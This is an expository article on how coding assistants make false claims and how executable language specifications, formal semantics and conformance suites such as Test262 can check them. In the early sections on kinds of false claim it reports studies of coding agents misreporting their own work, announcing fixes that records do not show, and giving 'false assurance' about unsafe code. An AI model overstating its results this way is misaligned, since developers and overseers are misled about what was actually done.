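# Using executable language specifications to measure and reduce false claims by coding assistants

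## What coding assistants get wrong and what can settle it

A coding assistant is a language model that writes computer code or answers questions about it. Some work in a chat window, while others are agents that can also edit files and run commands. Their output contains many factual claims, explicit or implied, such as that a function returns a sorted list, a library has an option for ignoring punctuation, or a database query is safe from attack. Some of these claims are false. Programming is unusual in that a machine can often settle whether a claim is true by running the program, looking up a name in the library's own index, or computing the answer from a mathematical definition of the language (a formal semantics).

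In JavaScript, `[10, 9, 1].sort()` returns `[1, 10, 9]`. A coding assistant might tell a programmer that it returns `[1, 9, 10]`, which is what Python's built-in `sorted([10, 9, 1])` returns. TC39, the committee that maintains the JavaScript standard, sets out the comparison step by step. If the caller supplies no comparison function, `sort()` converts both elements to strings and compares those, so "10" comes before "9" because "1" comes before "9". To get numerical order, the programmer has to write `[10, 9, 1].sort((a, b) => a - b)`, and the program won't crash if they forget. This mistake is so well known that typescript-eslint, a code-checking tool, has a rule called *require-array-sort-compare* that flags calls to `sort()` without a comparison function.

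A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. In the first and longest stage of training, its developer adjusts it to give high probability to whatever token came next in a very large body of text, including code. To answer a question, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, the software picks one and appends it, and the cycle repeats. The same procedure produces both code and explanations, and it doesn't use a compiler or a manual unless someone has connected one as a tool. This training most directly produces fluency, so the fluency of an answer about `sort()` is very weak evidence that the answer is true.

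Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, worked out which falsehoods to expect from such training. They start from an easier task, deciding whether a given statement is valid. Any text-generating model can be used for this task by comparing the probability it assigns to a statement with a fixed threshold. They prove that the model's rate of generating errors is at least about twice its error rate on this task, minus correction terms that are small when wrong answers far outnumber right ones and the model's probabilities are well calibrated. So where validity is hard to learn, the model will produce false output even if its training data contains no errors. Recurring patterns such as grammar are easy to learn, but isolated facts are hard. For example, if a fifth of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text,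 the model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong at this stage.

The placement of brackets follows patterns that recur in millions of code files, while the name of an optional argument in an obscure library may appear in only a handful, so on this account we would expect well-formed code with wrong details. A current assistant probably gets the `sort()` rule right when asked directly, because the rule is widely documented. Later training reduces such errors, but Kalai and colleagues point out that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, which favours models that always guess. On one set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly higher on plain accuracy than GPT-5-mini, even though o4-mini answered almost everything and got more than three quarters wrong, while GPT-5-mini often abstained and made far fewer errors.

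### Four kinds of false claim

A behaviour claim states what a program or a language construct does when it runs. The answer about `[10, 9, 1].sort()` is one.

An existence claim is a claim that a function, argument, type or package exists. Code usually implies the claim without stating it. *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation* (Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues, 2026) gives the example `CountVectorizer(stop_words='english', punctuation_pattern=r'\W')`. The class and its `stop_words` argument are real, but the model made up `punctuation_pattern`, which is a plausible name in that context.

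Claims about versions are behaviour or existence claims that also depend on a date, which is often unstated. `torch.compile(model)` is correct in current releases of the machine-learning library PyTorch but fails in releases before 2.0. *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs* (Gao, Fan and colleagues, 2025) lists this case among environment conflicts. Similarly, the JavaScript standard has required only since 2019 that `sort()` keep elements that compare as equal in their original order, according to MDN's reference page *Array.prototype.sort()*. An assistant's claim that the standard guarantees this order would have been false before then.

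The remaining kind of false claim concerns safety. An assistant might write `db.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'")` and add that the query is protected against injection, the attack in which a user types database commands into a form field, when the query is in fact vulnerable to it. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) catalogues incidents with coding agents and classifies 50 of them as "false assurance", meaning that the agent presented a flawed, unsafe or unverified solution in a highly authoritative tone.

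Coding assistants seem to make false statements about real code much more often than they invent names, though invented names get most of the attention. In *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran four models on 100 software-repair tasks. From the models' reasoning text, they extracted every claim about the task that evidence could confirm or refute, which came to 191 claims per run. An agent built on another model then searched the code and documentation and marked each claim supported, refuted or unresolved. It refuted 9.6% of all the claims, and 13.5% of those about how the existing code and its libraries behave or fit together. Most of the refuted claims misstated how existing code behaves, and a minority referred to things that do not exist. Replies from human developers show a similar pattern. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026), a study of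 review comments written by agents, counted 63 discussions in which developers rejected a comment as factually wrong or a false alarm, and 4 in which the agent had fabricated something about the code. The larger category is loosely defined (it includes a mistaken complaint about grammar), but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

Most false claims do no damage. Wang and colleagues found that 96.7% of successful runs contained at least one, but the agent recovered from the error or its patch never depended on it. However, they traced 127 of 188 incorrect patches to false claims. When they corrected such a claim just before submission, the agent repaired the linked defect in 89.0% of cases, which is fairly direct evidence that some false claims affect the code. Only 11.5% of the corrections were enough to complete the whole task.

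Answers to direct questions are no better in the published tests, which are mostly of models that developers have since replaced. *RubberDuckBench* (Mohammed, Ayad and colleagues, 2026) asked 20 models 15 questions about real projects and found false statements in 58.3% of responses on average. Fifteen questions is very few, but the researchers checked their own understanding of each one with small runnable scripts, which most such studies don't do. *CodeSimpleQA* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) asked 1,498 short questions across computing, and the best model, GPT-5, scored 67.2 out of 100 overall and 58.1 on programming languages. Another language model graded each reply by comparing it with a reference answer.

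Agents also misreport their own work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of 435 work reports. In a separate collection of disputed claims, most overstated success, such as by announcing that a fix works when the records do not show it. Settling such a claim requires the log of what the agent did, and a definition of the programming language will not help.

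### Bugs and hallucinations

Researchers call many of these errors hallucinations but disagree about which ones qualify. Miranda-Pena and colleagues adopt a textbook definition, a response "not faithful to the facts of the world", and count existing libraries, their interfaces and any context from the user as the facts. Hallucinations then include calling a missing function, inventing an argument and misstating the data types a library accepts. Such code would work if the imagined function or argument existed. They exclude syntax errors, which they compare to grammatical slips that break the internal rules of a language without asserting anything about the outside world.

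Other researchers count different errors as hallucinations. *Hallucination in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2025) has a class of "syntactic hallucinations" that includes missing brackets, which Miranda-Pena and colleagues exclude, and notes that no taxonomy is generally accepted. The survey of earlier work in *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) includes some schemes that sort errors by what they conflict with and others that sort them by what happens when the code runs. Gao and colleagues also require a hallucination to be confident and unfounded, whereas an ordinary mistake need not be. They admit that the two are hard to tell apart, since both may produce the same wrong output.

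Miranda-Pena and colleagues' definition has a practical advantage because anyone can check the library to see whether `CountVectorizer` accepts `punctuation_pattern`, while measuring a model's confidence is a research problem in itself. Because definitions vary, two papers' "hallucination rates" may measure different things, and readers should compare them only after checking what each paper counted.

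In the running example, the same misconception may lie behind both a bug and a hallucination. If an assistant writes `prices.sort()` in a program that should list the cheapest item first, the program has a bug, because the call is legal JavaScript but does the wrong job. If the assistant explains that `prices.sort()` puts numbers in ascending order, the explanation is a hallucination, because it contradicts external fact even though every name in it is real. A failing test would reveal the bug but not whether a false belief about the language caused it.

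### Specification, implementation and test suite

"JavaScript returns `[1, 10, 9]` for `[10, 9, 1].sort()`" can mean that the specification, the document that defines what the language must do, requires this result. It can also mean that some implementation, such as the V8 engine inside Chrome and Node.js, produces it. To check whether an implementation follows the specification, people run a conformance suite, a collection of small programs with required results. The specification, the suite and implementations agree on this example, but they don't always agree on others.

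Sometimes the error is in the specification. In the bug report *22.1.3.24.1 SortCompare doesn't define the sort order of string values*, Wirfs-Brock (2015) pointed out that the JavaScript standard's rules for `sort()` compared two strings with `<` but never defined what `<` meant there. A developer had noticed the gap because two JavaScript runtimes gave different results. The editors fixed the text in the 2016 edition. Until then, a claim about the order of certain strings could be true of one runtime and false of another, and the standard did not determine which runtime was correct.

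In other places the specification deliberately leaves a choice open. A comparison function for sorting should give opposite results when its arguments are swapped, but `(a, b) => (a > b ? 1 : 0)` does not. The standard makes the order produced by such functions "implementation-defined". According to MDN, Chrome and Safari return `[3, 1, 4, 1, 5, 9]` unchanged with this function, while Firefox sorts it. An assistant that promises a sorted result is therefore wrong, because JavaScript doesn't guarantee what Firefox does.

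The C standard goes further and leaves some behaviour undefined: it places no requirement on the result of some programs, such as certain ones that read a variable before giving it a value. This can make a test set unreliable. *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces* (2026) started with about 1,000 small C files whose reference answers came from a verification tool. Many of those answers turned out to depend on the compiler version, the machine or a reading of the standard, and others on settings that the models had never received, so the paper kept 179 of the files.

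Test suites contain mistakes too. Miranda-Pena and colleagues examined samples of apparent hallucinations from three Python benchmarks and attributed 2.8% to 6.5% of them to broken test cases. Others came from tests that were too narrow. For example, a program can set a chart's title in more than one valid way, but the benchmarks checked for the title in only one place. Both kinds of faulty test lower the model's score.

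### Oracles, precision and recall

In software testing, an oracle is whatever decides whether a result is correct. For claims by coding assistants, it may be a formal semantics, a conformance suite, a run of the program, or a type checker, which checks code for mismatched kinds of data without running it. It may also be a symbol table, which lists the names a library defines, or a package registry, a public index (such as PyPI for Python) from which tools install software by name. None of them is always right, so it helps to have a way to state how good each one is.

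Suppose an assistant makes 100 claims, 20 of which are false. A checker flags 15 claims, 12 of which are false, so it wrongly flags three true claims and misses eight false ones. Its precision is the share of flagged claims that are false, 12/15 or 80%. Its recall is the share of false claims that it flags, 12/20 or 60%. Either figure alone is easy to inflate. For example, a checker that flags every claim has a recall of 100% but a precision of only 20%.

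The checker's precision also depends on the assistant. If a better model makes only 5 false claims in 100, the same checker will catch 3 of them and still flag 3 or 4 true ones, so its precision falls to just under half.

Many claims remain unresolved. Wang and colleagues counted a claim as faulty only when evidence contradicted it and left out the unresolved ones, so they describe their 9.6% figure as a minimum.

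Oracles differ in the kinds of claim they can check. A formal semantics can supply answers for programs nobody has run before. *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (2025) used one to produce the right answers for its test of models. A registry can't do this, but it can almost instantly check the one kind of claim it covers.

| Oracle | Behaviour | Existence | Version | Safety |
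|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal semantics | Yes, within the part of the language it covers | Only names it defines | Only the edition it formalises | Only properties that someone has stated formally |
| Conformance suite | Only the cases in its tests | Built-in features that it tests | Yes, if the suite matches the edition | Rarely |
| Running the program | Yes, for the inputs and implementation tried | Yes, if execution reaches the name | Yes, with that version installed | Can expose a flaw, cannot rule one out |
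| Type checker or symbol table | Only the types of values | Yes, where its information is complete | Yes, for the version it has loaded | Only flaws that show up as type errors |
| Package registry | No | Packages only | Which releases exist | No |

The easiest check is to look a name up in a symbol table or a registry, but this settles only existence claims, which Wang and colleagues' evidence suggests are the smaller part of the problem. Checking a claim about behaviour requires running the code or consulting a semantics, and a run covers only the inputs someone thought to try. For example, `[3, 2, 1].sort()` returns `[1, 2, 3]`, so a tester who tried only that input would accept the false account of `sort()`. Safety claims are harder to settle because they usually cover every input an attacker might choose. Even a thousand failed injection attempts would not prove the assurance about the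 database query, though one success would refute it. Finding a package in a registry doesn't show that it is safe either, since anyone can register a package under a name that a model has invented.

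## How a language specification is made to run

Most specifications are written for people to read. To use one as an oracle, someone has to turn it into rules that a computer can apply to a program without human judgement. Computer scientists have long known how to do this, and *The Definition of Standard ML* did it for a language of realistic size in 1990. Most standards still don't include such rules. In *SpecTec has been adopted*, Rossberg (2025) describes the usual standard as a grammar accompanied by "pretty prose, hidden assumptions, and wishful thinking".

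### Small-step rules

A tiny language might have only whole numbers, addition, variables and assignment. One program in it is `x = 2 + 3`. The state is the value of each variable at a given moment, and here it starts as {x: 0}. A configuration pairs the code still to be run with the state, so this program starts in the configuration ⟨x = 2 + 3, {x: 0}⟩.

A small-step operational semantics is a set of rules for moving from one configuration to the next. Each rule has a conclusion, which is the step it permits. It may also have premises, which are conditions that must hold before the step can happen. Our program needs three rules:

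```
Add            if    n is the sum of n1 and n2
               then  ⟨n1 + n2, s⟩  →  ⟨n, s⟩

Assign-Right   if    ⟨e, s⟩  →  ⟨e′, s⟩
               then  ⟨x = e, s⟩  →  ⟨x = e′, s⟩

Assign               ⟨x = n, s⟩  →  ⟨done, s with x set to n⟩
```

In these rules, `e` stands for any expression, `n` for any number, `x` for any variable and `s` for any state. Assign doesn't fit the starting configuration, because `2 + 3` is not yet a number. Assign-Right fits if `2 + 3` can take a step. Add lets it step to `5`, the sum of 2 and 3, so the program becomes `x = 5`. Assign now fits and sets `x` to 5 in the state.

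| Configuration | Rule for the next step |
|---|---|
| ⟨x = 2 + 3, {x: 0}⟩ | Assign-Right, with Add meeting its premise |
| ⟨x = 5, {x: 0}⟩ | Assign |
| ⟨done, {x: 5}⟩ | None, because the program has finished |

This table is a short proof that the program leaves 5 in `x`. A computer can build the table by repeatedly finding a rule that fits and applying it. Software that does this for all the rules of a language is an interpreter for that language.

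Sometimes no rule fits even though the program hasn't finished. Suppose we add a rule for reading variables and then run `x = y + 3` in a state with no entry for `y`. The run gets stuck and the semantics gives no result, which is useful for C.

Some semantics are big-step instead. Their rules relate a program and its starting state directly to the outcome. For example, if `e` has the value `n` in state `s`, then running `x = e` in `s` ends with `x` set to `n`. Such rules are easier to read, but they skip the intermediate configurations, so they are poorly suited to concurrency, where the steps of several running programs can interleave.

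### The K framework

Assign-Right computes nothing. It only allows work inside an assignment to go ahead, and a real language needs a rule like it for almost every place where one expression can sit inside another. The K framework, a system for defining programming languages, replaces most of these rules with annotations. Roşu, in *Specifying Languages and Verifying Programs with K*, marks the grammar entry for assignment `strict(2)`, which means that K must evaluate the second argument (the right-hand side) first. A single rule then covers the assignment:

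```
rule <k> X:Id = V:Val => V ...</k>
     <state>... X |-> (_ => V) ...</state>
```

K keeps a configuration in labelled cells. Here the `k` cell holds the remaining code and the `state` cell holds the variables. The arrow `=>` means "replace with". K replaces the whole assignment in the code with its value `V`, and replaces the old value of `X` in the state with `V`. The dots stand for everything the rule leaves unchanged.

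K's rules are coarser than small-step rules because each one describes a construct whose parts already have values. For `x = 2 + 3`, the K derivation uses a rule for addition and then the rule for assignment, without the small-step rule Assign-Right. Both styles end with 5 in `x` but use different rules to get there, which matters when a model must name the rules as well as the result, as in the benchmark PLSemanticsBench.

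The command `kompile` turns a finished language definition into an interpreter, and `krun` runs programs on it. Roşu's example program adds the whole numbers from 100 down to 1 and leaves the total, 5050, in the variable `s`. With other options, the same definition yields tools that search through a program's possible executions, run the program on symbols instead of particular inputs, or prove properties of the program. Roşu argues that without a shared definition, every compiler and analyser contains its own version of the language, and people have to correct the same misunderstanding in each tool.

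Researchers have written K definitions of Java 1.4, C11 and the 2009 edition of JavaScript (ES5), but Lee, Jeong and colleagues (2026) write in *P4-SpecTec* that they know of no language whose standardisation process has adopted one.

### JavaScript: running the prose

A definition that researchers write separately from a standard soon falls behind it. Between the 2016 and 2019 editions of the JavaScript standard, an average of about 9,600 algorithm steps changed with each yearly release, according to *JavaScript Language Design and Implementation in Tandem* (Ryu and Park, 2024). In 2019 Park, then a doctoral student at KAIST in South Korea, noticed that the standard's English reused the same phrases, so a program might be able to parse the sentences and compile them like code. This idea led to a tool called ESMeta.

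The tool ESMeta can run the JavaScript standard because the standard is written as numbered steps that read like pseudocode. For example, the steps for evaluating one form of array literal begin "Let array be ! ArrayCreate(0)". ESMeta translates this into `let array = [! (ArrayCreate 0)]`, a line in a small language designed for the purpose. The exclamation mark means that the operation cannot end in an error here. A question mark in its place would mean that it can, and that if an error occurs, the algorithm stops and passes it on. ESMeta also builds a parser from the standard's grammar, which together with the translated steps forms a JavaScript interpreter.

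Following the text this literally exposes its mistakes. Ryu and Park extracted an interpreter from the 2019 edition and ran 18,064 applicable tests from Test262, the official conformance suite. The interpreter failed 1,709, and Ryu and Park traced all the failures to nine errors in the standard, four of which nobody had reported. A human reader would probably have guessed the intended meaning in many of these places.

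A 2020 draft of `Math.round` contained one such slip. The draft converts the argument `x` to a number, `n`, but then tests whether `x` instead of `n` is below 0.5. At that point `x` may still be a string or an object, and the standard's notation allows such comparisons only between numbers. ESMeta's type checker catches this kind of error without running any JavaScript. It would presumably also have caught the undefined `<` between strings that Wirfs-Brock found in the rules for `sort()`.

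TC39 adopted the tool in November 2022. The type checker now runs on every proposed change to the standard, and the extracted interpreter runs every new or changed test in Test262. The standard's prose is still the official definition of the language.

### `sort()` by the standard's own steps

ESMeta's input includes the clauses that settle the claim about `[10, 9, 1].sort()`. In TC39's current text, `sort()` first copies the elements into a list. It then compares pairs of them with the operation `CompareArrayElements`, which takes two elements, `x` and `y`, and the caller's comparison function, if there is one.

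When the operation compares 10 and 9, steps 1 to 3 have no effect because they handle only `undefined` elements. Step 4 does not apply because the caller supplied no comparison function. Steps 5 and 6 convert the elements to the strings "10" and "9". Step 7 tests whether "10" is less than "9". LogRocket's *sort()method* explains that JavaScript orders strings by the numeric codes of their characters. The first characters, "1" and "9", have codes 49 and 57, so "10" is less than "9". Step 8 returns −1, which puts 10 before 9.

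| Elements | Strings compared | Result | Required order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 9 | "10" and "9" | −1 | 10 before 9 |
| 10 and 1 | "10" and "1" | 1 | 1 before 10 |
| 9 and 1 | "9" and "1" | 1 | 1 before 9 |

In the middle row the first characters are equal, and "1" counts as smaller because "10" starts with it. The only order that fits all three results is 1, 10, 9. `sort()` writes the values back into the original array in this order and returns that array, so `[1, 10, 9]` is correct.

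The same steps disprove two related claims that an assistant might make. `sort()` does not leave the original array unchanged, because it writes the sorted values back to that array. A comparison function cannot move `undefined` to the front, because when either value is `undefined`, steps 1 to 3 return a result before step 4 can call the function.

ESMeta includes a debugger that runs in a web browser and steps through a JavaScript program and the standard's algorithms together.

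### WebAssembly: rewriting the specification

WebAssembly (Wasm) is a low-level language that browsers can run and compilers for languages such as C++ and Rust can produce. Its standard has always included both a complete formal semantics and a prose version of the same rules. Both used to be written by hand, and anyone who wanted machine-checked proofs about the language had to translate the rules into a third form.

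*Wasm SpecTec* (Breitner, Lindley and colleagues, 2023) replaced the separate versions with a single source. An author writes each rule once, in a plain-text notation close to the mathematics, and the software generates the typeset formulas, the prose, an interpreter and definitions for proof assistants (programs that check mathematical proofs).

Wasm instructions take their inputs from a stack, so `2 + 3` becomes two instructions that push numbers and one that adds them. Filled in with these values, the SpecTec rule permits this step:

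```
(CONST I32 2) (CONST I32 3) (BINOP I32 ADD)  ~>  (CONST I32 5)
```

`I32` is the type of 32-bit integers. The rule's premise is that the function `$binop`, applied to the operator and the two numbers, gives the result `c`, which is 5 here. Another rule covers operations with no result, such as dividing by zero. Its conclusion is a trap, which is Wasm's term for stopping with an error.

Both premises are equations, not instructions, so SpecTec has to work out an order of execution, a process called animation. In the premise `$binop(...) = c`, the value of `c` is still unknown, so SpecTec turns the equation into an instruction to compute the left-hand side and name the result `c`. In the rule for traps, the equation contains no unknowns, so it becomes a test of whether the two sides are equal. Breitner and colleagues' interpreter passed all 23,778 tests they ran from the official suite.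 They left out the tests for SIMD, a group of instructions that process several numbers at once.

The Wasm Community Group, which develops the standard, voted in March 2025 to write future editions in SpecTec. By then the developers had found numerous errors in the handwritten prose, Rossberg reports, and had added all of Wasm 2.0. SpecTec is now in WebAssembly's official *spec* repository, along with the reference interpreter and the test suite.

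Animation doesn't work for every rule. Wasm's type system includes the rule that type A is a subtype of type B if there is some type C such that A is a subtype of C and C is a subtype of B. This is clear as mathematics, but it gives a computer no way to find C. Lee and colleagues point out that SpecTec therefore cannot run Wasm's type-checking rules. As of the vote, its interpreter used the older reference interpreter for type checking, so passing the tests was evidence only about the rules for execution.

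### P4: no firm specification to start from

ESMeta and Wasm-SpecTec (Lee and colleagues' name for the Wasm tool) each started from a precise standard. P4, a language for programming network switches and similar devices, had only a 190-page official document in informal prose. For example, the document describes the `if` statement by reference to "standard syntax and semantics familiar from many programming languages". The reference compiler, p4c, often did not behave as the document described.

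Lee and colleagues pieced together a semantics from the document, the compiler and earlier partial formalisations, and asked the P4 Language Design Working Group about unclear cases. They reused SpecTec's notation but restricted the rules so that they need no animation. Whoever writes a rule must mark which parts are inputs, and each premise, read from top to bottom, may use only values that are already known. The Wasm subtyping rule would fail this check because nothing supplies C. The restriction also makes the type-checking rules executable, which P4 needs because its type checker computes information that programs need at run time.

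The `if` statement shows how formal rules replaced the appeal to familiarity. Under one rule, if the condition evaluates to true and running the "then" branch gives a certain outcome, the whole statement has that outcome. A matching rule covers the false case. The team chose big-step rules like these for readability, and the rules leave out concurrency. The software merges the two rules into a prose description in which the condition is evaluated once, before branching.

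The work exposed 24 errors, nine in the document and 15 in the compiler and its test generator. Some corrections to the document brought it into line with practice. For example, it had prohibited certain automatic conversions of function arguments, but 98 of the compiler's test programs relied on them, so the working group changed the document to permit them. Before that change, an assistant that called such a conversion legal would have contradicted the document but agreed with the compiler. JavaScript's first standard developed in a similar way. Ryu and Park quote a recollection that when committee members were unsure about an edge case, two of them would try it in their own implementations, and if the results matched, that became the rule.

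In March 2026 the P4 working group adopted P4-SpecTec with conditions. These include documentation, a tutorial and a period during which the group maintains the old and new versions side by side. *SpecTrum* (2026) extends the approach beyond programming languages, using P4-SpecTec to test software that runs the Ethereum blockchain.

ESMeta has an advantage for checking coding assistants because it works from the same text that programmers read, so anyone who disputes a verdict can read the numbered step behind it. But few standards are regular enough to parse this way. Most languages are probably closer to P4, where someone has to decide what the language means before a machine can run the definition, and an assistant's claim may concern a point nobody has decided.

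### C and undefined behaviour

The C standard deliberately leaves many points undecided, and how it does so affects which claims about a program can be true. Behaviour is *implementation-defined* if each compiler must make and document a choice, such as how many bits an `int` has. It is *unspecified* if the compiler may choose among permitted options without documenting the choice, such as the order in which it evaluates a function's arguments. It is *undefined* if the standard places no requirements on it. A claim about implementation-defined behaviour can be true of a named compiler, but if a program's behaviour is undefined, any claim that the language guarantees a particular result is false.

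Roşu gives this example:

```
int x = 0;
return (x = 1) + (x = 2);
```

Under the C standard, a program that evaluates `(x = 1) + (x = 2)` is undefined, because it changes `x` twice without anything that fixes the order of the changes. Simple small-step rules nevertheless give the sum as 3, since a C assignment is also an expression whose value is the value assigned. The order of the assignments affects only the final value of `x`, which is 2 if the left one goes first and 1 if the right one does. Two compilers that Roşu mentions, GCC 4 and Microsoft's, produced programs that return 4, presumably because they carried out both assignments and then added `x` to itself. Two formal analysis tools, Havoc and Frama-C, also accepted 4.

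The semantics has to track more than the values of variables, because every order of evaluation gives 3 and trying them all would not reveal the problem. One way is to add to the configuration a set, W, of the variables that the program has changed since the last point at which C fixes the order of events. The rule for assignment then gets an extra premise, that `x` is not in W, and its conclusion adds `x` to W. In Roşu's program W starts empty, so the first assignment succeeds and W becomes {x}. The premise then fails for the other assignment, so no rule applies and the run is stuck. The tool can then report undefined behaviour and name the expression responsible.

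Researchers have used the K definition of C as a checker of this kind, including in work on finding small test programs that trigger compiler bugs. They need the checker to exclude programs with undefined behaviour, because a strange result from such a program is not a compiler bug. Cerberus, a semantics of C developed at the University of Cambridge, translates a program into a smaller language that makes the permitted orders of evaluation explicit. It can then explore the possible executions and report undefined behaviour.

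If an assistant says that Roşu's program returns 4, running the program under GCC 4 would appear to confirm the claim, but running it in an executable semantics would show that C does not guarantee that result. A run of the semantics still covers only one input, as any run does. Covering many inputs at once requires symbolic tools, which K can also generate.

Some languages are designed to have no undefined behaviour. Rossberg reports that Wasm is one of them, and that researchers verified this by machine before the first version of the standard came out.

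### Gaps and errors in executable specifications

None of these systems covers a whole language. ESMeta leaves out modules, which let a JavaScript program span several files, and atomics, which coordinate access to shared memory. Lee and colleagues report that Michael Ficarra, an editor of the JavaScript standard, said "it doesn't have to cover everything to be useful". ESMeta's page lists 31,537 Test262 tests as available to it, while the full suite already had 48,854 when Ryu and Park wrote. In Wasm, the section on numeric operations was still handwritten at the time of the 2025 vote, so the definition of addition did not come from SpecTec, although the rule for `2 + 3` did.

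The lack of library coverage is a bigger gap for anyone checking coding assistants. The JavaScript standard defines `sort()`, but it doesn't define web pages, network requests or the packages that programmers install. A definition of Python wouldn't normally describe the arguments of `CountVectorizer`. To settle a claim about a library, a checker would have to run the library's own code or read its documentation.

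Definitions also go out of date. Researchers have formalised ES5 in K, and *A Coq Mechanization of JavaScript Regular Expression Semantics* (2024) reports that most of it has also been translated by hand for the proof assistant Coq. ES5 dates from 2009, and Ecma International (2026) approved the standard's 17th edition on 30 June 2026. A checker based on ES5 would not cover most features added since. Automatic extraction largely removes this problem for the parts that it covers. ESMeta can build an interpreter from any version in the standard's repository, so it can also be used to check a claim against the edition that was current on a particular date.

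An interpreter that follows the text exactly will reproduce the text's errors, as the 1,709 failed tests showed. A mathematical specification can also be wrong. Ryu and Park note that machine-checked proofs exposed bugs in the first Wasm specification despite its complete formal semantics. Developers look for such errors by running test suites, but the suites also have faults and exclusions. Lee and colleagues excluded 134 of 1,871 tests, and P4-SpecTec's type checker passed all the rest. Some of the excluded tests concerned features outside the current version of P4 or peculiarities of the compiler, and others involved unresolved disputes. The researchers acknowledge that the exclusions may involve subjective judgement and that passing the tests doesn't guarantee correctness.

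Finally, an executable specification can make the language look more settled than it is. TC39's text leaves the sequence of comparisons in `sort()` to the implementation, but an interpreter has to use a particular sequence. If the comparison function is consistent, the sequence affects only details such as how many times `sort()` calls the function. Browsers disagree on the result for an inconsistent function such as `(a, b) => (a > b ? 1 : 0)`, but the interpreter will still return a single array. A checker that treats this array as the only correct answer will mark some true claims false. To avoid this, the checker would first have to test whether the comparison function meets the standard's conditions for consistency, and return "not determined" if it doesn't.

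## Conformance suites as evidence about a language

Test262, JavaScript's official conformance suite, has a `non-deterministic` flag for tests of behavior that the standard leaves open. Neither passing nor failing a flagged test is reliable evidence of conformance. Tests without the flag have a required result, so the suite is in effect a large collection of facts about JavaScript that a machine can check.

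### Inside a test

TC39's *Test262 Authoring Guidelines* include a model test for `String.fromCodePoint`, a function that turns a number into the character with that number in Unicode, the international catalogue of characters. The highest number in Unicode is 1,114,111, which programmers usually write in base 16 as `0x10FFFF`. Slightly shortened, the code is:

```
assert.sameValue(String.fromCodePoint(0x10FFFF), '\u{10FFFF}');

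assert.throws(RangeError, function () {
  String.fromCodePoint(0x10FFFF + 1);
});
```

A comment above the code identifies the clause of the standard and quotes its steps. One step requires a `RangeError` if the number is below 0 or above `0x10FFFF`. The `sameValue` assertion checks that the highest permitted number gives the right character, and the `throws` assertion checks that the next number up causes a `RangeError`. If either assertion fails, the engine fails the test.

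Other tests contain code that an engine must reject. For example, `var var = var;` has to produce a `SyntaxError` before any of the program runs. One test file listed on Searchfox checks for the same error when code spells the keyword `as` with Unicode escape sequences.

TC39 runs the Test262 project and accepts tests from anyone. The suite had over 50,000 test files in May 2025, according to TC39's *Test262*, and a proposed feature can't reach the last stage before standardisation without tests. Every test must rest on citable text in the standard or in an advanced proposal, so anyone who doubts a test can look up the relevant clause, as with ESMeta. Tests also may not forbid extensions that the standard allows, so the suite can't refute a claim that some engine has an extra feature.

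WebAssembly's suite works similarly. Its tests call a function and give the required result or trap. C has no free official suite of comparable standing. Compiler writers often use the "torture" tests that the GCC compiler's developers wrote for their own product. These tests show what those developers expect, not necessarily what the standard requires. Shape of Code's *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* (2026) also mentions a free collection of tests for the C standard's 80 constraint clauses, rules whose violation a compiler must report.

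### What a pass and a failure prove

A pass proves that one version of one engine gave the required result for the inputs in the test. The model test tries only one of the 1,114,112 permitted numbers, so an engine that returned the wrong character for all the others would still pass. An interpreter such as ESMeta's can compute the result of `String.fromCodePoint(65)` to check an assistant's claim about it, but the suite can settle the claim only if it contains a test for that case or a very similar one.

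When an engine fails a conformance test, the engine may have a bug, the test may be wrong, or the two may follow different editions of the standard. For example, the correct result of `[].sort({})` depends on the edition. A Firefox contributor, anba, in *Throw TypeError when comparator is not callable in [Typed]Array.prototype.sort*, noted that the 2018 edition made `sort()` check its argument on entry. The call must now throw a `TypeError` because `{}` isn't a function. Under the earlier rules, it would presumably have returned the empty array, since sorting an empty array requires no comparisons.

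For a time, Apple's engine ran `Array.prototype.sort` without an error when the argument was a non-callable object, although it should have thrown a TypeError. *Array.prototype.sort should throw TypeError if param is a not callable object* (isol2, 2018) reported the bug in August 2018. Two months earlier, a comment on WebKit Bugzilla (2018) had listed new Test262 failures after a change to the engine, including `comparefn-nonfunction-call-throws.js`. The bug and that test failure may have had the same cause.

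In *Exposing Bugs in JavaScript Engines through Test Transplantation and Differential Testing*, Lima, Silva and colleagues (2020) found that 5% to 15% of Test262's tests regularly failed in the most popular JavaScript engines, which they attributed to how quickly the standard changes. Someone who checks an assistant's claim by running code in an engine should therefore find out whether that engine passes the tests for the relevant feature.

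### Errors and gaps in the suite

JSCert, a Coq translation of ES5, exposed some of Test262's faults. TC39 acknowledges that the suite may contain errors and doesn't consider its coverage complete.

In *Automated Conformance Testing for JavaScript Engines via Deep Compiler Fuzzing*, Ye, Tang and colleagues (2021) report a bug that no test in Test262, the JavaScript conformance suite, covered, although the suite had over 38,000 tests by then. The bug was in the Rhino engine's version of `substr`, which extracts part of a string. Under the standard, if the length is given as `undefined`, the result runs to the end of the string, so `"Name: Albert".substr(6, undefined)` should return "Albert". Rhino returned an empty string. To find such bugs, the researchers trained GPT-2, an early language model, to write random JavaScript programs. Their tool then used the standard's numbered steps to pick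 awkward arguments for the functions in those programs, such as `undefined` and infinity. It found 158 bugs in ten engines, and the engines' developers confirmed 129 of them. Test262 now includes 21 of the generated tests.

Loring and Kinder (2021), in *Systematic Generation of Conformance Tests for JavaScript*, looked for gaps using dynamic symbolic execution. Their tool runs a function on an ordinary input and records the condition the input met at each branch. It then uses a constraint solver to find an input that would take a different branch. Suppose a program sets `y = x + x`, tests whether `x > 10` and, if so, tests whether `y < 20`. A run with `x = 5` never reaches the inner test. The solver returns `x = 25`, which does. It then finds that no `x` can satisfy both conditions, so there are no more paths to try.

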